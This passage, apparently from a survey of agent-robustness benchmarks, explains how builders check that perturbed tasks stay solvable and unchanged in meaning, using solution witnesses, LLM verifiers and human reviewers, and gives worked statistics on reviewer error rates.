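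Their examples include both safe and doubtful cases. A passenger asks how many suitcases their reservation allows, and the clean tool reports one bag in economy class. Appending a question about in-flight meals does no harm. In another variant, the tool reports three bags in first class. If it gives that answer on every call and no other tool has the right one, even a perfect agent will say three and fail. In a third variant, the tool returns a "service unavailable" error, and the agent can succeed only if a later call works or another tool has the information.

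Wang and colleagues found that execution failures of this kind lowered the average score more than any other tool fault, to 0.31. The share of that loss due to weak agents depends on how often the service recovered.

### A model with partial hints

A model that solves a changed task can show that the wording, as well as the tools, still allows a solution. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates customer-service tasks from sequences of tool calls, then makes the tasks harder without changing the sequences. The simulated customer withholds or misstates details, and the database gains decoys, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats.

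Their checks on each new task begin with a program that replays the reference calls to confirm that they run and that the records they mention exist. Keren and colleagues warn that a successful replay does not show whether the customer's instructions contain enough information, which is the problem with order 1042.

A verifier agent then attempts the task in conversation with the simulated customer. It receives the reference calls in shuffled order with some arguments hidden. If it saw every argument, it could copy the calls and ignore the conversation. With no hints, it might fail a sound task just because the task is hard.

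The verifier's hint omits 30% of each call's arguments, rounded up. In the refund task, `get_order` has one argument, the customer's name, so the verifier sees only that it should call the tool. `refund_item` has three arguments, the order, the item and the card, and the verifier sees two of them. If the hint omits the order number, the verifier has to find it, and it will fail if `get_order` no longer returns it.

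The verdict depends on which argument the hint hides. If the hint hides the card but shows order 1042, the verifier can complete the impossible variant. If the hint names the lamp, the verifier can solve the ambiguous request. A builder who knows which details the edit affected should always hide those and choose any others to hide at random.

The same risk applies to one of Keren and colleagues' own tasks, in which a passenger insists on paying with a MasterCard that isn't in his profile and accepts his Visa only if the agent objects. A hint that mentions the Visa would give the verifier the detail that the perturbation was designed to obscure.

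Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on 136 tasks from an older benchmark that other researchers had since corrected. They counted a task as invalid if the correction changed an action or substantially rewrote the instructions, and as valid if it needed no correction.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tasks | 42 | 77 |
| Invalid tasks | 8 | 9 |
| Share of accepted tasks that were valid | 100% | 97% |
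| Share of valid tasks that the verifier accepted | 75% | 83% |

They conclude that a task the verifier accepts is almost certainly valid. But most of these tasks were valid to begin with, and accepting every retail task without checking it would have been right 90% of the time. Judging by the retail figures, the verifier accepted about two of the nine invalid tasks. Across both domains, it accepted about 12% of invalid tasks and 80% of valid ones. At these rates, if half of a batch of variants were invalid, about 87% of the accepted variants would be valid. This estimate is rough because it rests on 17 invalid tasks.

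The verifier also rejected about a fifth of the valid tasks, and these were probably among the harder ones. It ran on Gemini-3-Flash, which was also one of the tested agents, so discarding the tasks it rejected could favour tasks that suit that model. A builder should have someone check a rejected variant before discarding it.

Inspecting only the unsolved tasks takes little work. Keren and colleagues' finished set had 278 tasks, including 15 that no tested agent solved. They examined all 15 by hand, judged them valid and attributed the failures to the agents.

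Hinted runs are also cheap. Running one task with Gemini-3-Flash cost about 8 cents, so two attempts at each of 1,000 variants would cost about $150. Generating, hardening and verifying a task cost about $2.50 in total.

### Checking every condition by hand

Chen and colleagues had people check their tasks. SkillShift-Bench tests whether web agents can reuse procedures they have already learned after a website changes. It has 355 tasks on copies of GitLab, Magento and WordPress, which people use to develop software, manage online shops and publish websites. Each task appears under six conditions:

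- the original site;
- the original site with a changed layout and page code;
- the original site with pop-ups that block clicks;
- a newer version or different theme of the site;
- the newer version with a changed layout and page code;
- the newer version with pop-ups that block clicks.

For each family of related tasks, the reviewers check that the instruction is valid, the scorer is correct, and the necessary functions exist in both versions of the site. They also confirm that an executable solution exists under each of the six conditions. Only families that pass go on to the next stage.

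Checking all six conditions matters because a path that works on one page may not work on another. For example, a pop-up may block a button that works on the original page. The checking takes considerable work, since 355 tasks under six conditions make 2,130 combinations.

Chen and colleagues distinguish this validation from a human baseline, which would measure how often people succeed at the tasks. A reviewer who finds a working path may have used knowledge that the agent lacks, such as where a menu is hidden in the new version. Tests with people who have only the agent's information provide stronger evidence but take more effort.

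Chen and colleagues describe running the check before generating the changed versions, although it covers all six conditions. Repeating it on the finished versions is safer, especially as the pop-up timing is adjustable. A task that can be solved with one pop-up may become impractical if another appears after every click.

### Random faults lower the best possible score

Some tests make tools fail at random during a run, so chance can decide whether a task is solvable. Suppose each call fails independently with probability f, the agent may try each call k times, and the task needs n successful calls. One call fails on every attempt with probability fᵏ. An agent that never makes a mistake therefore finishes the task with probability

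(1 − fᵏ)ⁿ.

If each call fails 30% of the time and the agent gets three attempts, a call eventually succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. A task that needs eight calls can then be completed in about 80% of runs (0.973⁸). A perfect agent would score 100% on the clean task and 80% on the variant, a drop of 20 points even though the agent has no weakness.

| Calls the task needs | One attempt per call | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
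|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 69% | 90% | 99% |
| 8 | 6% | 47% | 80% | 98% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 22% | 65% | 96% |

The ceiling falls as tasks get longer, so a tester could wrongly conclude that agents are more brittle on long tasks. The ceiling also hides real differences. An agent that solves 75% of clean tasks and handles every fault as well as possible would score about 60% with eight calls and three attempts, so a score of 55% is much closer to the best possible result than the clean rate suggests.

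Dividing the observed rate by the ceiling corrects for this on average, if the faults are independent and the ceiling is the same for every task. Individual results are still noisy, because a perfect agent's score on 100 such tasks would typically vary by about four points between sets of random faults.

The builder can remove the problem by drawing the faults before the run. Each fault should be tied to a particular tool and attempt, such as the first two calls to `refund_item`, so that every agent gets the same fault whenever it makes that call. A program can then reject any draw in which a necessary call fails on every permitted attempt. It should draw again for the same task, because discarding the task would remove a fifth of the eight-call tasks and more than a third of the 16-call tasks, making the test easier.

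*Bench2Robust* (2026) controls whether and how the agent can recover from each tool failure. In some episodes the agent has to retry the failed call, in others it has to switch to an equivalent tool, and in the rest it has to recognise that the task can no longer be completed. Tool failures lowered success in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten sets of tasks, by up to 46.7 points. Because the benchmark fixes the outcome of each fault, bad luck cannot explain these losses. Results from the episodes with no solution still need to be reported separately.

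### Budgets that the extra work exhausts

With a 30% failure rate, retries raise the eight-call task to about 11 calls on average. If the harness stops the agent after ten calls, a perfect agent finishes the task in only 38% of runs, compared with 80% when the only limit is three attempts per call.

A replayed script can succeed on a variant that exceeds a model's limits, because the script usually runs outside the harness. The script uses no context and takes almost no time, while a model has to read every tool result and decide what to do next. A variant that adds long tool responses can exceed the model's context limit even though the script completes it in a second. The builder should count the calls, time and tokens that the recovery needs, and run at least one model in the real harness to confirm that the task can be solved.

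*ToolMisuseBench* (2026) specifies explicit budgets as well as faults such as timeouts and rate limits, so a reader can check whether a retry fits within the budget. In PlanBench-XL, the agent can see its limit of 100 turns. The shortest solutions take five to nine calls and a task takes about 25 turns on average, so even the longer routes that remain after blocking probably fit within the limit.

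If a variant needs a larger budget, the clean task should get the same increase. Otherwise the two tasks differ in budget as well as in the perturbation, and the extra budget may hide part of the drop in performance by letting the agent correct mistakes that it couldn't correct within the clean task's budget.

### Changes that work only one at a time

Two changes that each leave a task solvable can make it impossible when combined. Suppose the customer's original request includes the order number. One variant deletes the number, but the agent can recover it with `get_order`. Another disables `get_order`, but the agent can use the number in the request. If a builder applies both changes, the agent has no way to find the order.

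Budgets can cause the same problem. If the harness allows three calls and the refund needs two, the agent has room for one failed call or one extra lookup, but not both.

A witness for each separate change therefore doesn't prove that the task can be solved when the changes are combined. The number of combinations also grows quickly. The 22 perturbation types in AgentRobustBench would form 231 pairs. PlanBench-XL avoids this problem for blocked tools because its program checks the whole set of blocked tools at once and always leaves a path to a solution.

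*ToolRobustBench* (2026) tested agents on 15,456 variants that each used one family of perturbation, and on a selection that mixed families. It found that an agent's robustness to a mixture cannot be inferred from the weaker of its two single-family results. Two moderate difficulties may compound each other, or some mixtures may be infeasible. Telling these explanations apart requires a witness for the mixture itself.

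Builders can screen out many bad combinations of changes before running anything. They can list every place where the agent could find each fact the task requires, and which of those places each change removes. In the refund example, the order number appears in the request and in the result of `get_order`, so a program can reject any combination that removes both.

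## Using language models to review changes in meaning

A program can confirm that a builder changed only one sentence, and a working solution can confirm that the changed task is still solvable. A variant can pass both checks even if its meaning has changed. Suppose a builder adds "My sister might want the lamp after all" to the refund request. Every original word is still there and the reference solution still runs, but a sensible agent would now ask whether the customer wants the refund.

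Added data can cause the same trouble. If the March order gains a "reading light", the database still has only one item called "lamp", yet the customer could mean either item. A rewording can also point to a different item, because "the lamp I got in March" may be one the customer ordered in February. Ordinary code can't settle these questions because the answers depend on how a reasonable reader would understand the words. Test builders with hundreds of variants often have a language model review them.

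### Why similarity scores are a poor filter

A filter that takes less compute scores how similar two texts are. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and cosine similarity compares the two lists, with 1 as the highest score. The builder keeps a rewording if its score is above some threshold.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check of this kind in a deployed agent system. The check was meant to flag a rewritten instruction whose meaning had changed, using a similarity score below 0.60 as the threshold. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients who report chest tightness, and the pair scored 0.9608. The check missed all 56 edits that broke the meaning, and the lowest score among them was 0.832.

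A higher threshold doesn't help much, because changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a faithful rewrite can replace nearly every word. In Frias's test texts, a reversed instruction shared about 72% of its words with the original, and a full faithful rewrite shared about 6%. A threshold strict enough to catch reversals therefore also rejects good paraphrases. Even when Frias tuned the threshold on the test data itself, the check's accuracy, averaged over broken and faithful edits, never exceeded 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worst on changed quantities and on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", either of which can easily break an agent's task.

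Some embedding models are better at telling reversals from paraphrases. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, the two strongest models gave the paraphrase the higher score 79% to 90% of the time. But the best threshold changed with the amount of overlap, and switching the deployed check to one of these models didn't improve it. The test sets were small and came from one project, so these figures are rough. *Sentence Smith* (2025) supports the general point, though. It found that embedding models made errors in about 29% of cases with negated sentences, compared with about 9% when a more general word replaced a specific one.

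Numbers cause the same problem. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for p in 24 = 2p and in 24 = 3p. The questions differ by one character, but the answers are 12 and 8.

### Four checks in AgentPerturb

AgentPerturb uses a separate model, which Xu and colleagues call a verifier, to accept or reject its variants. The verifier receives the clean task, the edit, the component and type of change that the generator declared, and a note on how to score the result. It then makes four checks.

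| Check | What the variant must satisfy | Could a program decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Single target | The other components and the grader's files are identical, byte for byte | Yes |
| Goal | Numbers, dates, names, output requirements and the expected result are the same | Only in part |
| Solvability | At least one path still leads to the expected result | Only with a witness |
| Executability | The files are well formed, and the declared tools respond | Yes |

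The solvability check depends on the type of edit. If the edit removed a fact, the verifier must state whether the agent can recover it from elsewhere or by asking. If the edit added irrelevant text, every fact needed for the solution must remain. If the edit introduced an error, the agent must be able to detect or repair it during the run.

If a variant fails any of the four checks, the pipeline discards it and generates another. Xu and colleagues do not let the verifier repair variants, which is sensible because the repairs would go unreviewed. They also do not let it rate difficulty, so it is not allowed to reject a variant for being hard.

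A program can make two of these checks more reliably than a language model can. Where the benchmarks have their own validators for file formats and test execution, Xu and colleagues use them. The solvability check has a different weakness, because the verifier reads the task without attempting it. If `get_order` stopped returning order numbers, a verifier that saw only the request and the tool descriptions could easily conclude that the refund was still possible.

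Xu and colleagues don't report a human audit of the verifier, which model they used for it, how many variants it rejected, or whether they limited the number of attempts. They read 30 failed runs to examine the agent's behaviour, not the verifier's decisions. The share of invalid variants in AgentPerturb is therefore unknown.

### Separate reviews in RSE-Bench

*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* describes a more careful review for RSE-Bench. When the builders add material to an agent's files, they use one request to a model to check whether the task is still valid. The model has to quote the task's constraints word for word and, before rejecting a variant, identify the specific harm, such as a changed constraint on the input, lost evidence, or a new fact that competes with the right one. This discourages vague objections. For example, adding an input sheet doesn't violate a requirement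 for exactly one output sheet.

In a separate request, a second reviewer checks only for ambiguity, meaning whether the material now contains two conflicting facts that apply equally well, with nothing visible to tell them apart. Neither reviewer sees the other's verdict, and a rejection by either is final. The builders also don't accept a change if a reviewer answers "uncertain", the reply is garbled or the connection fails.

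The reviewers have to distinguish interference, which is the purpose of the test, from a second correct answer, which is a defect. If a question concerns 1 January 1982, a clearly labelled record from 1 January 1981 is fair interference because the question rules it out, though a careless agent may still copy it. If the question asks for "the date of this document", a second date on the page may also be correct. In the shop example, a lamp ordered in May is interference, while a second lamp ordered in March is a second correct answer.

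The reviewers accept background chatter and unrelated chores added to a request. They reject new constraints, changes to the required output, false statements about the material, and hints. When the grader runs or inspects the agent's work, they also reject any request, however polite, to edit something the original question names. For example, if the question names the user's March order, they would reject "If you get a moment, add a note to my March order" because the note would change the database that the state check compares.

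RSE-Bench doesn't show its reviewers how any agent scored on a variant. Seeing that every agent had failed might bias a reviewer toward judging the variant broken, or toward approving it as a demanding test. Reviewers of added material also receive it in finished form, without the generator's explanation of why it is harmless, so a persuasive explanation can't sway them.

### Whether to show the reference answer

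RSE-Bench shows reviewers the reference answer for questions about scanned documents. It withholds the answer for file-based tasks, because the reference is a finished workbook or a set of tests rather than a short string. Instead, the generator has to name a phrase in the added material that distinguishes it from the real evidence. For example, if a task asks for lot codes beginning with PK, the added codes might begin with ZX.

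A reviewer who has the answer can easily spot an edit that changes it or gives it away. But knowing the answer can make an ambiguity harder to notice. Someone who knows that the lamp should be refunded will probably read "the item I ordered in March" as the lamp, even if the customer ordered other items that month. It seems safer to ask one reviewer, who hasn't seen the answer, to list every outcome that would satisfy the request, and then to compare that list with the expected outcome. Another reviewer can then use the answer to check whether the edit gives it away.

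Having models solve the variant isn't a reliable substitute for reading it. *FormInv* (2026) examined paraphrased maths problems from the MathCheck benchmark, whose builders had already checked that the wording was plausible. One paraphrase changed "four times as old as" to "four times more than", which strictly means five times. Another changed a weight of 498 to 998. *FormInv*'s automatic check, which compares several models' answers, missed these errors because the models kept giving the original answer. A model may read "four times more" loosely, as many people do, or recognise the problem and ignore the new wording.

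In mathematics, a proof checker can do part of the review. *RePro* (2026) keeps a rewritten problem only if a machine-checked proof supports its reference answer. Agent tasks have no close equivalent, since replaying the reference solution tests the tools and data but not the request.

### Which model, and how many

A model may approve too many of its own edits. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had several models insert deliberate flaws into questions and source texts, then had each model review the results. On average, models approved 91.0% of their own edits, compared with 82.1% in cross-model reviews. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse, with 75.7% approval for its own edits and 97.3% in cross-model reviews. Using a reviewer from another model family is therefore a reasonable precaution, although the bias varies in size and direction.

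Liang and colleagues used two models from the GPT-4.1 family, one to rephrase questions and the other to check that the meaning hadn't changed. They report an equivalence error of almost zero for the finished questions, but they measured it with the same checker that had already filtered those questions, so the error couldn't have come out much higher.

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each pass 10% of invalid variants, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they make the same errors. Two independent reviewers also reject more valid variants than one would. If each passes 90% of valid variants, only 81% pass both.

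Muhamed and colleagues found that agreement between some model reviewers was barely above chance, with a Cohen's κ as low as 0.061, and kept only the edits that every model approved. An expert who checked samples of 180 approved edits from each of their two benchmarks still rejected 6.9% of the single-document edits and 11.7% of the multi-document ones. That difference could be due to chance, but errors are probably harder to spot in longer material.

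Asking the same model several times can leave most of its mistakes undetected. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a model voted three times on whether two requests would lead to the same edit, and its majority verdict matched a person's on 93 of 100 pairs. The votes split on only four pairs, and the majority was wrong on two of them. The other five errors were unanimous, so a person reviewing only the split votes would have missed them.

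### How often reviewers are wrong

Published error rates vary widely, partly because the studies asked different questions. The lowest come from *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), where people judged whether two wordings of a short question "ask the exact same thing". In *FaithformBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 and people judged whether perturbations of mathematical reasoning steps were valid. For *perturber*, IBM's library of 68 text perturbations, Tran (2026) had a Llama model judge whether each edit preserved the meaning, and included edits meant to change it as a control.

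| Study | Result |
|---|---|
| *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* | People agreed with the automatic check on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs, depending on the benchmark |
| *FaithformBench* | 95.9% agreement, and the model was the stricter side in 7 of 9 disagreements |
| *Edit Recommendation* | 93% agreement on 100 pairs |
| Tran | The model called 15% of the edits meant to change content "same meaning" |
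| Muhamed and colleagues | 6.9% and 11.7% of the accepted edits failed an expert's check |
| Liang and colleagues | The checker passed 25% and 32% of the pairs that two people, judging separately, called different |

The last row follows from the accuracy, precision and recall that Liang and colleagues report. Their checker rejected none of the pairs that either person accepted, so its only errors were accepting bad variants. The figures are consistent with a sample as small as 52 pairs, so the true rates could be well above or below these. Liang and colleagues gave the checker the correct answer, which should have made its job easier.

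Tran's model approved only 67% of the ordinary edits, which were supposed to be harmless, partly because of the question it was asked. Adding a persona or an emotional opening changes a message, so a model asked whether the meaning is the same may reject the edit even though the task is unaffected. A reviewer of agent tasks should judge whether the same outcome is still correct, and the prompt should list the kinds of added text that are acceptable.

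Tran also measured how much each edit changed the text, to make sure the model wasn't approving variants that had hardly changed. He used edit distance, a count of changed characters, instead of embedding similarity because edit distance was less strongly correlated with the model's verdicts (−0.37, against 0.57 for similarity) and so gave a more independent check.

The builder can't work out how many accepted variants are invalid from an agreement rate alone, because that also depends on how many candidates were invalid. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates are invalid, and the reviewer passes 10% of those and 90% of the valid ones. It accepts 3 invalid variants and 63 valid ones, so about 4.5% of the accepted variants are invalid. For an agent that solves 75% of valid variants and no invalid ones, that adds about 3.4 percentage points to the measured drop in success rate. With the checker used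 by Liang and colleagues, 10% to 12% of the accepted variants would be invalid.

A better generator also reduces the share of invalid variants among those accepted. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), three annotators unanimously accepted 97% of the rewrites on the first pass. If only 3% of candidates are invalid and the reviewer passes 10% of those, about 0.3% of the accepted variants are invalid.

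All these studies are about judging text, and none covers a complete agent task with its database, tools and grader. The rates for agent variants are probably worse.

### Retrying until a variant passes

When a reviewer rejects a variant, the builder can generate another. Some tasks are much harder to change safely than others, and these tasks get more of the retries, which can raise the invalid share. If every task were equally easy to perturb, the share would stay at 4.5% however many attempts the builder allowed.

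Suppose that 80 of 100 tasks are easy, with 15% of their candidates invalid, and the other 20 are hard, with 90% invalid. The average is still 30%, and the reviewer is unchanged.

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with an accepted variant | Invalid variants among them | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 3.0 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 88 | 6.0 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 97 | 10.2 | 10.5% |
| No limit | 100 | 11.5 | 11.5% |

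For hard tasks, half of the accepted variants are invalid, and unlimited retries guarantee that each task gets an accepted variant. If a task has no valid variant of the required kind, anything the reviewer accepts is a mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake is 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten.

Failures can concentrate in a minority of items. *TaoBench* (2026) used a model to translate mathematical statements into the standard library of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and retried until each translation compiled and passed a check that it was equivalent to the original. Of 150 statements, 120 went through without an error. The other 30 had 154 failed equivalence checks and 79 compilation errors, an average of almost eight failures each.

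AgentPerturb is susceptible to this problem. Xu and colleagues describe a first step in which a model picks a component and a type of change that suit the task. But all 25 tasks in each benchmark had a variant in all twelve families, so this step apparently ruled nothing out. When a family suited a task badly, the pipeline had to keep generating variants until the verifier accepted one.

RSE-Bench allows at most three attempts for scanned documents. For file-based tasks, the generator gets a second try only if its reply was malformed, and the rejection of a well-formed reply is final. RSE-Bench also records every rejection, so readers can see where retries were used.

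Giving up on a task can also skew the results, because the remaining tasks are easier to perturb and agents may handle those better. When builders give up on a task, they should drop the clean version too, as with any invalid variant, and report how many tasks they dropped for each kind of change.

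## Human validation

Nobody has measured how often model reviewers are wrong about complete agent tasks, so a builder who relies on them needs people to check at least some of the variants they accept. A human reviewer reads a variant and judges whether the requested task is unchanged, while a human solver carries out the task with the perturbation in place. Reviewers and solvers miss different faults, though researchers sometimes substitute one for the other.

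| Fault in a refund variant | Reviewer | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| "The item I ordered in March" fits two items | Probably notices, unless they already know the answer | May guess the lamp and pass |
| The new wording gives away the order number | Notices when comparing it with the clean request | Finishes sooner and sees nothing wrong |
| `get_order` no longer returns order numbers | Probably misses it | Gets stuck |
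| A pop-up's close button clears the refund form | Misses it in a screenshot | Finds out on the first click |
| The expected database contains two refunds | Notices only by inspecting the grader's files | Does the task correctly and fails, if the grader scores the run |

Reviewers are better at judging whether a perturbed task keeps its meaning, and solvers are better at finding out whether it can still be solved. Rewordings and added data therefore mostly need reviewers, while tool faults and interface changes mostly need solvers.

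### People who do the task

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, used solvers to check a benchmark of 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on Android, for agents that operate websites and phone apps. To create 42 types of noise, including pop-ups, delays, fake search bars and incoming calls, they injected code into saved working copies of real websites and edited the source code of open-source apps.

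Seven agents attempted each compatible task three times in the clean version and three times in the noisy one. A task counted as solved in a version if any of the three attempts at that version succeeded. Every agent did worse with noise, with relative losses ranging from 13.8% for OpenManus to 78.6% for AppAgent, which went from solving 14 of the 35 mobile tasks to solving three.

The researchers inspected representative noisy environments while they were running to check that the noise looked as intended, appeared reliably, and didn't break the task or unrelated functions. In a pilot study, annotators then performed a stratified subset of the tasks under noise to confirm that the goal was unchanged and the task still possible. The annotators completed every task within ten steps, which is the agents' limit.

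Wu and colleagues don't report how many tasks or annotators the pilot included, or what instructions the annotators received. In the other half of the pilot, the annotators judged recordings of agents' runs, and they agreed with the grader, GPT-5.5, on 94.44% of the success verdicts and 97.22% of the safety verdicts. These percentages equal 34 and 35 out of 36, and the agreement statistics reported with them also match 36 recordings exactly. The figures therefore suggest that this half used 36 recordings, though a multiple of 36 is possible.

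If there were 36 recordings, people attempted at most 36 noisy tasks, and probably fewer because the subset included clean runs. That is too few to cover all 42 noise types, a few of which reduced the agents' success to zero. The high agreement supports only the grader, not the validity of the variants.

### Whether human success shows that a variant is fair

A person may complete a variant using information that an agent lacks, so human success doesn't prove that the agent could have completed it, though the variant's creators often conclude that it does. Many of RealGUINoise's web tasks use copies of familiar sites such as Amazon, YouTube and Wikipedia, and a regular visitor knows where the real search bar is. A person also watches the screen continuously, while Claude Computer Use gets screenshots and could miss a message that appears and vanishes between two of them. OpenManus gets no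 images in this set-up, only messages and the output of its tools.

People and agents count steps differently. In RealGUINoise, a step is one cycle in which an agent observes, decides and acts, and some agents perform several operations in one cycle. Wu and colleagues don't treat step counts as interchangeable between agents, and ten steps by a person shouldn't be treated as equivalent to ten steps by an agent either.

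A reviewer reading a variant usually sees more of the task at once than the agent does. In RSE-Bench, the agent's harness keeps the three most recent tool results whole and shortens older ones to 500 characters. The agent can repeat a call to see an old result, but that uses one of its 40 steps. A reviewer with the whole workbook open could easily decide that the correct evidence is still usable when the agent would have trouble keeping it in view.

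Agents also have advantages over people. Browser-Use reads a page's underlying structure and selects buttons by number, so a tiny close button or washed-out colours may hardly affect it, though either could stop a person from finishing the task. A language model can read a long backstory or a page in another language much faster than most people. Human failure therefore doesn't prove that a variant is impossible, and the builder should inspect the variant before discarding it.

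Human success is much better evidence that a variant is solvable when the solver works under the agent's conditions. For the refund task, the solver would get the request and the tool list as text, type calls such as `get_order`, and read the raw results. The harness would count the calls and stop the solver at the agent's limit, and the grader would score the final database. The solver shouldn't have attempted the clean version, since anyone who has would already know the order number and which item to refund. They should also record every guess, because a correct guess about an ambiguous request would otherwise look like proof that the variant is sound.

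With enough human solvers, a builder can also measure how much people's success rate drops from clean tasks to variants, as the study of 378 people labelling attacked texts did. A large drop among people working under the agent's conditions would be a reason to inspect the variants, although a fair perturbation can also make a task harder for people.

### People who read the variants

Most projects use human reviewers, probably because reading a task takes less time than doing it. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* describes an audit of RSE-Bench's instruction and evidence noise, the two types that change the task the agent sees. For each noise type in each of the six benchmarks, the builders randomly drew 30 variants that had passed the automatic checks and the model reviewers, for a total of 360 draws. For evidence noise, each draw is a group of tasks that share the same added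 material, and the annotators check every question in the group.

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models treat an unsafe action differently when they judge it and when they choose what to do. It contains 300 pairs of situations that differ in one fact, such as whether a policy permits an upload. Here the edit is supposed to change the right answer, but reviewers still have to confirm that nothing else changed. Two annotators checked 120 pairs, covering every combination of fact and setting.

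To test models that grade research agents, *Time to REFLECT* (2026) plants a known error in a recorded run or report and checks whether the grading model gives the original a higher score. Even the best models did so in fewer than 55% of cases, which is another reason not to rely on model reviewers alone. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise in language processing checked every pair of original and altered versions that passed the automatic filters. The finished set has 472 pairs.

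*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) generated simulated rooms and workplaces in which an agent has to discover what a task requires. For example, an agent told to clear a workbench may find a 50 kg cable spool that it can't lift without a partner. Programs checked each scenario, trained annotators judged whether its instructions were clear and its tasks feasible and solvable, and scripted agents replayed the solutions. Of 2,100 candidate scenarios, 1,500 passed all three checks. Replaying the solutions catches some problems that annotators miss when reading, but the scripted agents know everything about the environment, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary agent could find the solution.

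| Study | What people checked | Who checked | How they decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* | 30 variants per benchmark and noise type | Three of the researchers | All three must pass it, and "unsure" counts as a fail | No pass rate in the account of the audit |
| Chen and colleagues | 120 of 300 pairs | Two annotators | Both must pass it on five questions | 87.5% passed |
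| *Time to REFLECT* | Every pair | Two annotators with expertise in the field | Discussion settles disagreements | κ of 0.86 |
| Wang and colleagues | Scenarios from a pool of 2,100 | Trained annotators | Set criteria for clarity, feasibility and solvability | κ of 0.84 |

### Who judges, and what they see

RSE-Bench's annotators belong to the team that built it. They understand the tasks and rules well, but because they know what each variant was meant to say, they may miss ambiguities that an outsider would notice. Some tasks, such as research reports or legal work, still need an expert annotator. One builder and two outsiders who know the subject seem better than three builders.

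REFLECT's annotators completed a calibration round on separate examples before the main study. Calibration reduces disagreements over what the questions mean. It can also teach annotators the builders' assumptions, so the practice examples should show how to apply the criteria without revealing the intended answers to real variants.

In RSE-Bench, the annotators see the clean task, the variant as the agent would receive it, and the reference answer if there is one. They don't see the model reviewers' verdicts or any agent's results. Hiding the verdicts is sensible because annotators may look less carefully if they know a model approved the variant.

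People and models can both miss an ambiguity in a variant if they see the clean task and the answer from the start. The builder can therefore show annotators the variant alone first, and then the clean task, which they need to tell whether a rewording has given away a fact the agent was supposed to look up.

### The question and the vote

RSE-Bench's annotators judge only whether the variant keeps the original task intact. This single judgment covers the goal, the required output, the evidence, hints, additional correct answers and contradictions. It is quick to make, but when the answer is "no", the builder can't tell from it what to repair.

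SameFact had two annotators check 120 pairs on five separate properties, which shows where the problems were. Both annotators passed 105 pairs on all five properties, and between 107 and 119 pairs on each property individually. Of the 15 pairs that failed at least one property, 13 failed the same one, so the builder could fix most of the faults by concentrating on it.

Asking reviewers whether a perturbation changed something can also mislead, so they need to say whether it changed the correct outcome. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, studied decisions that follow explicit rules, such as approving an application only if the applicant has both residency and employment. Removing the proof of residency reverses an approval, but it doesn't change the outcome for an applicant who has no job, because that application would be rejected anyway.

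Zhang and colleagues separate these judgments when they build their pairs. GPT-5.4 rewrites one piece of evidence and leaves the rule and all other evidence unchanged. A model then judges the affected condition from the full evidence, without knowing the expected label or the type of edit, and a program applies the rule to determine the decision. People also review the labels.

Human review of agent tasks could work the same way. A reviewer would list the outcomes that fit the new request and a program would compare the list with the expected database, so the reviewer would not have to decide whether a task was "intact".

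The voting rule depends on whether the builder wants to remove invalid variants or count them. Suppose each of three annotators misses 20% of invalid variants and wrongly rejects 5% of valid ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Invalid variants that pass | Valid variants that fail | Failure rate if 5% are really invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must pass it | 0.8% | 14.3% | 18.5% |
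| Two of three must pass it | 10.4% | 0.7% | 5.2% |

Keeping only the variants that all three reviewers accept removes nearly all the invalid ones, but counting every rejected variant as invalid would greatly overstate their number. A majority vote gives a much more accurate count but lets more invalid variants through. A builder can use the unanimous rule to decide which variants to keep, and discuss the disputed ones to estimate the true share that are invalid. Both rules help much less than the table suggests if the reviewers make the same mistakes.

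Counting "unsure" as a fail makes sense when annotators are checking whether a variant is ambiguous, because a careful reader's doubt is evidence of ambiguity. But an annotator may also be unsure because they don't know enough about the subject. The builder should record the reason for each "unsure" and send the cases where the annotator lacked subject knowledge to an expert.

### Agreement beyond chance

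Two annotators can agree often just because they both pass nearly every variant. If each passes 95% of variants at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them on average. Cohen's κ corrects for this chance agreement.

SameFact's annotators gave the same answer 96.0% of the time. On the hardest property, both passed 107 pairs, and κ depends on how the other 13 divide. Suppose both annotators rejected four, one annotator alone rejected eight, and the other alone rejected one. They would agree on 92.5% of pairs, but chance alone would produce 86.7% agreement, so κ would be only about 0.44. A κ that low means that the annotators agreed poorly about which variants were invalid, not that many were, so the builder needs a clearer question or a third opinion.

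The agreement scores of 0.86 in REFLECT and 0.84 in GroundAct show that annotators applied the criteria consistently, but annotators who share a mistaken assumption can agree on the same wrong verdict. The builder can estimate how many faults reviewers miss by adding deliberately broken variants to the set and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### What a sample can show

If a builder checks n variants at random and finds no fault, the largest invalid share v that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

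(1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05.

The answer is about 3/n. The table also shows how many points those invalid variants could add to the measured drop for an agent that solves 75% of valid variants and no invalid ones.

| Variants checked, with no failures | Invalid share could be up to | Points it could add to the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 7.1 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.2 |
| 180 | 1.7% | 1.2 |
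| 300 | 1.0% | 0.7 |

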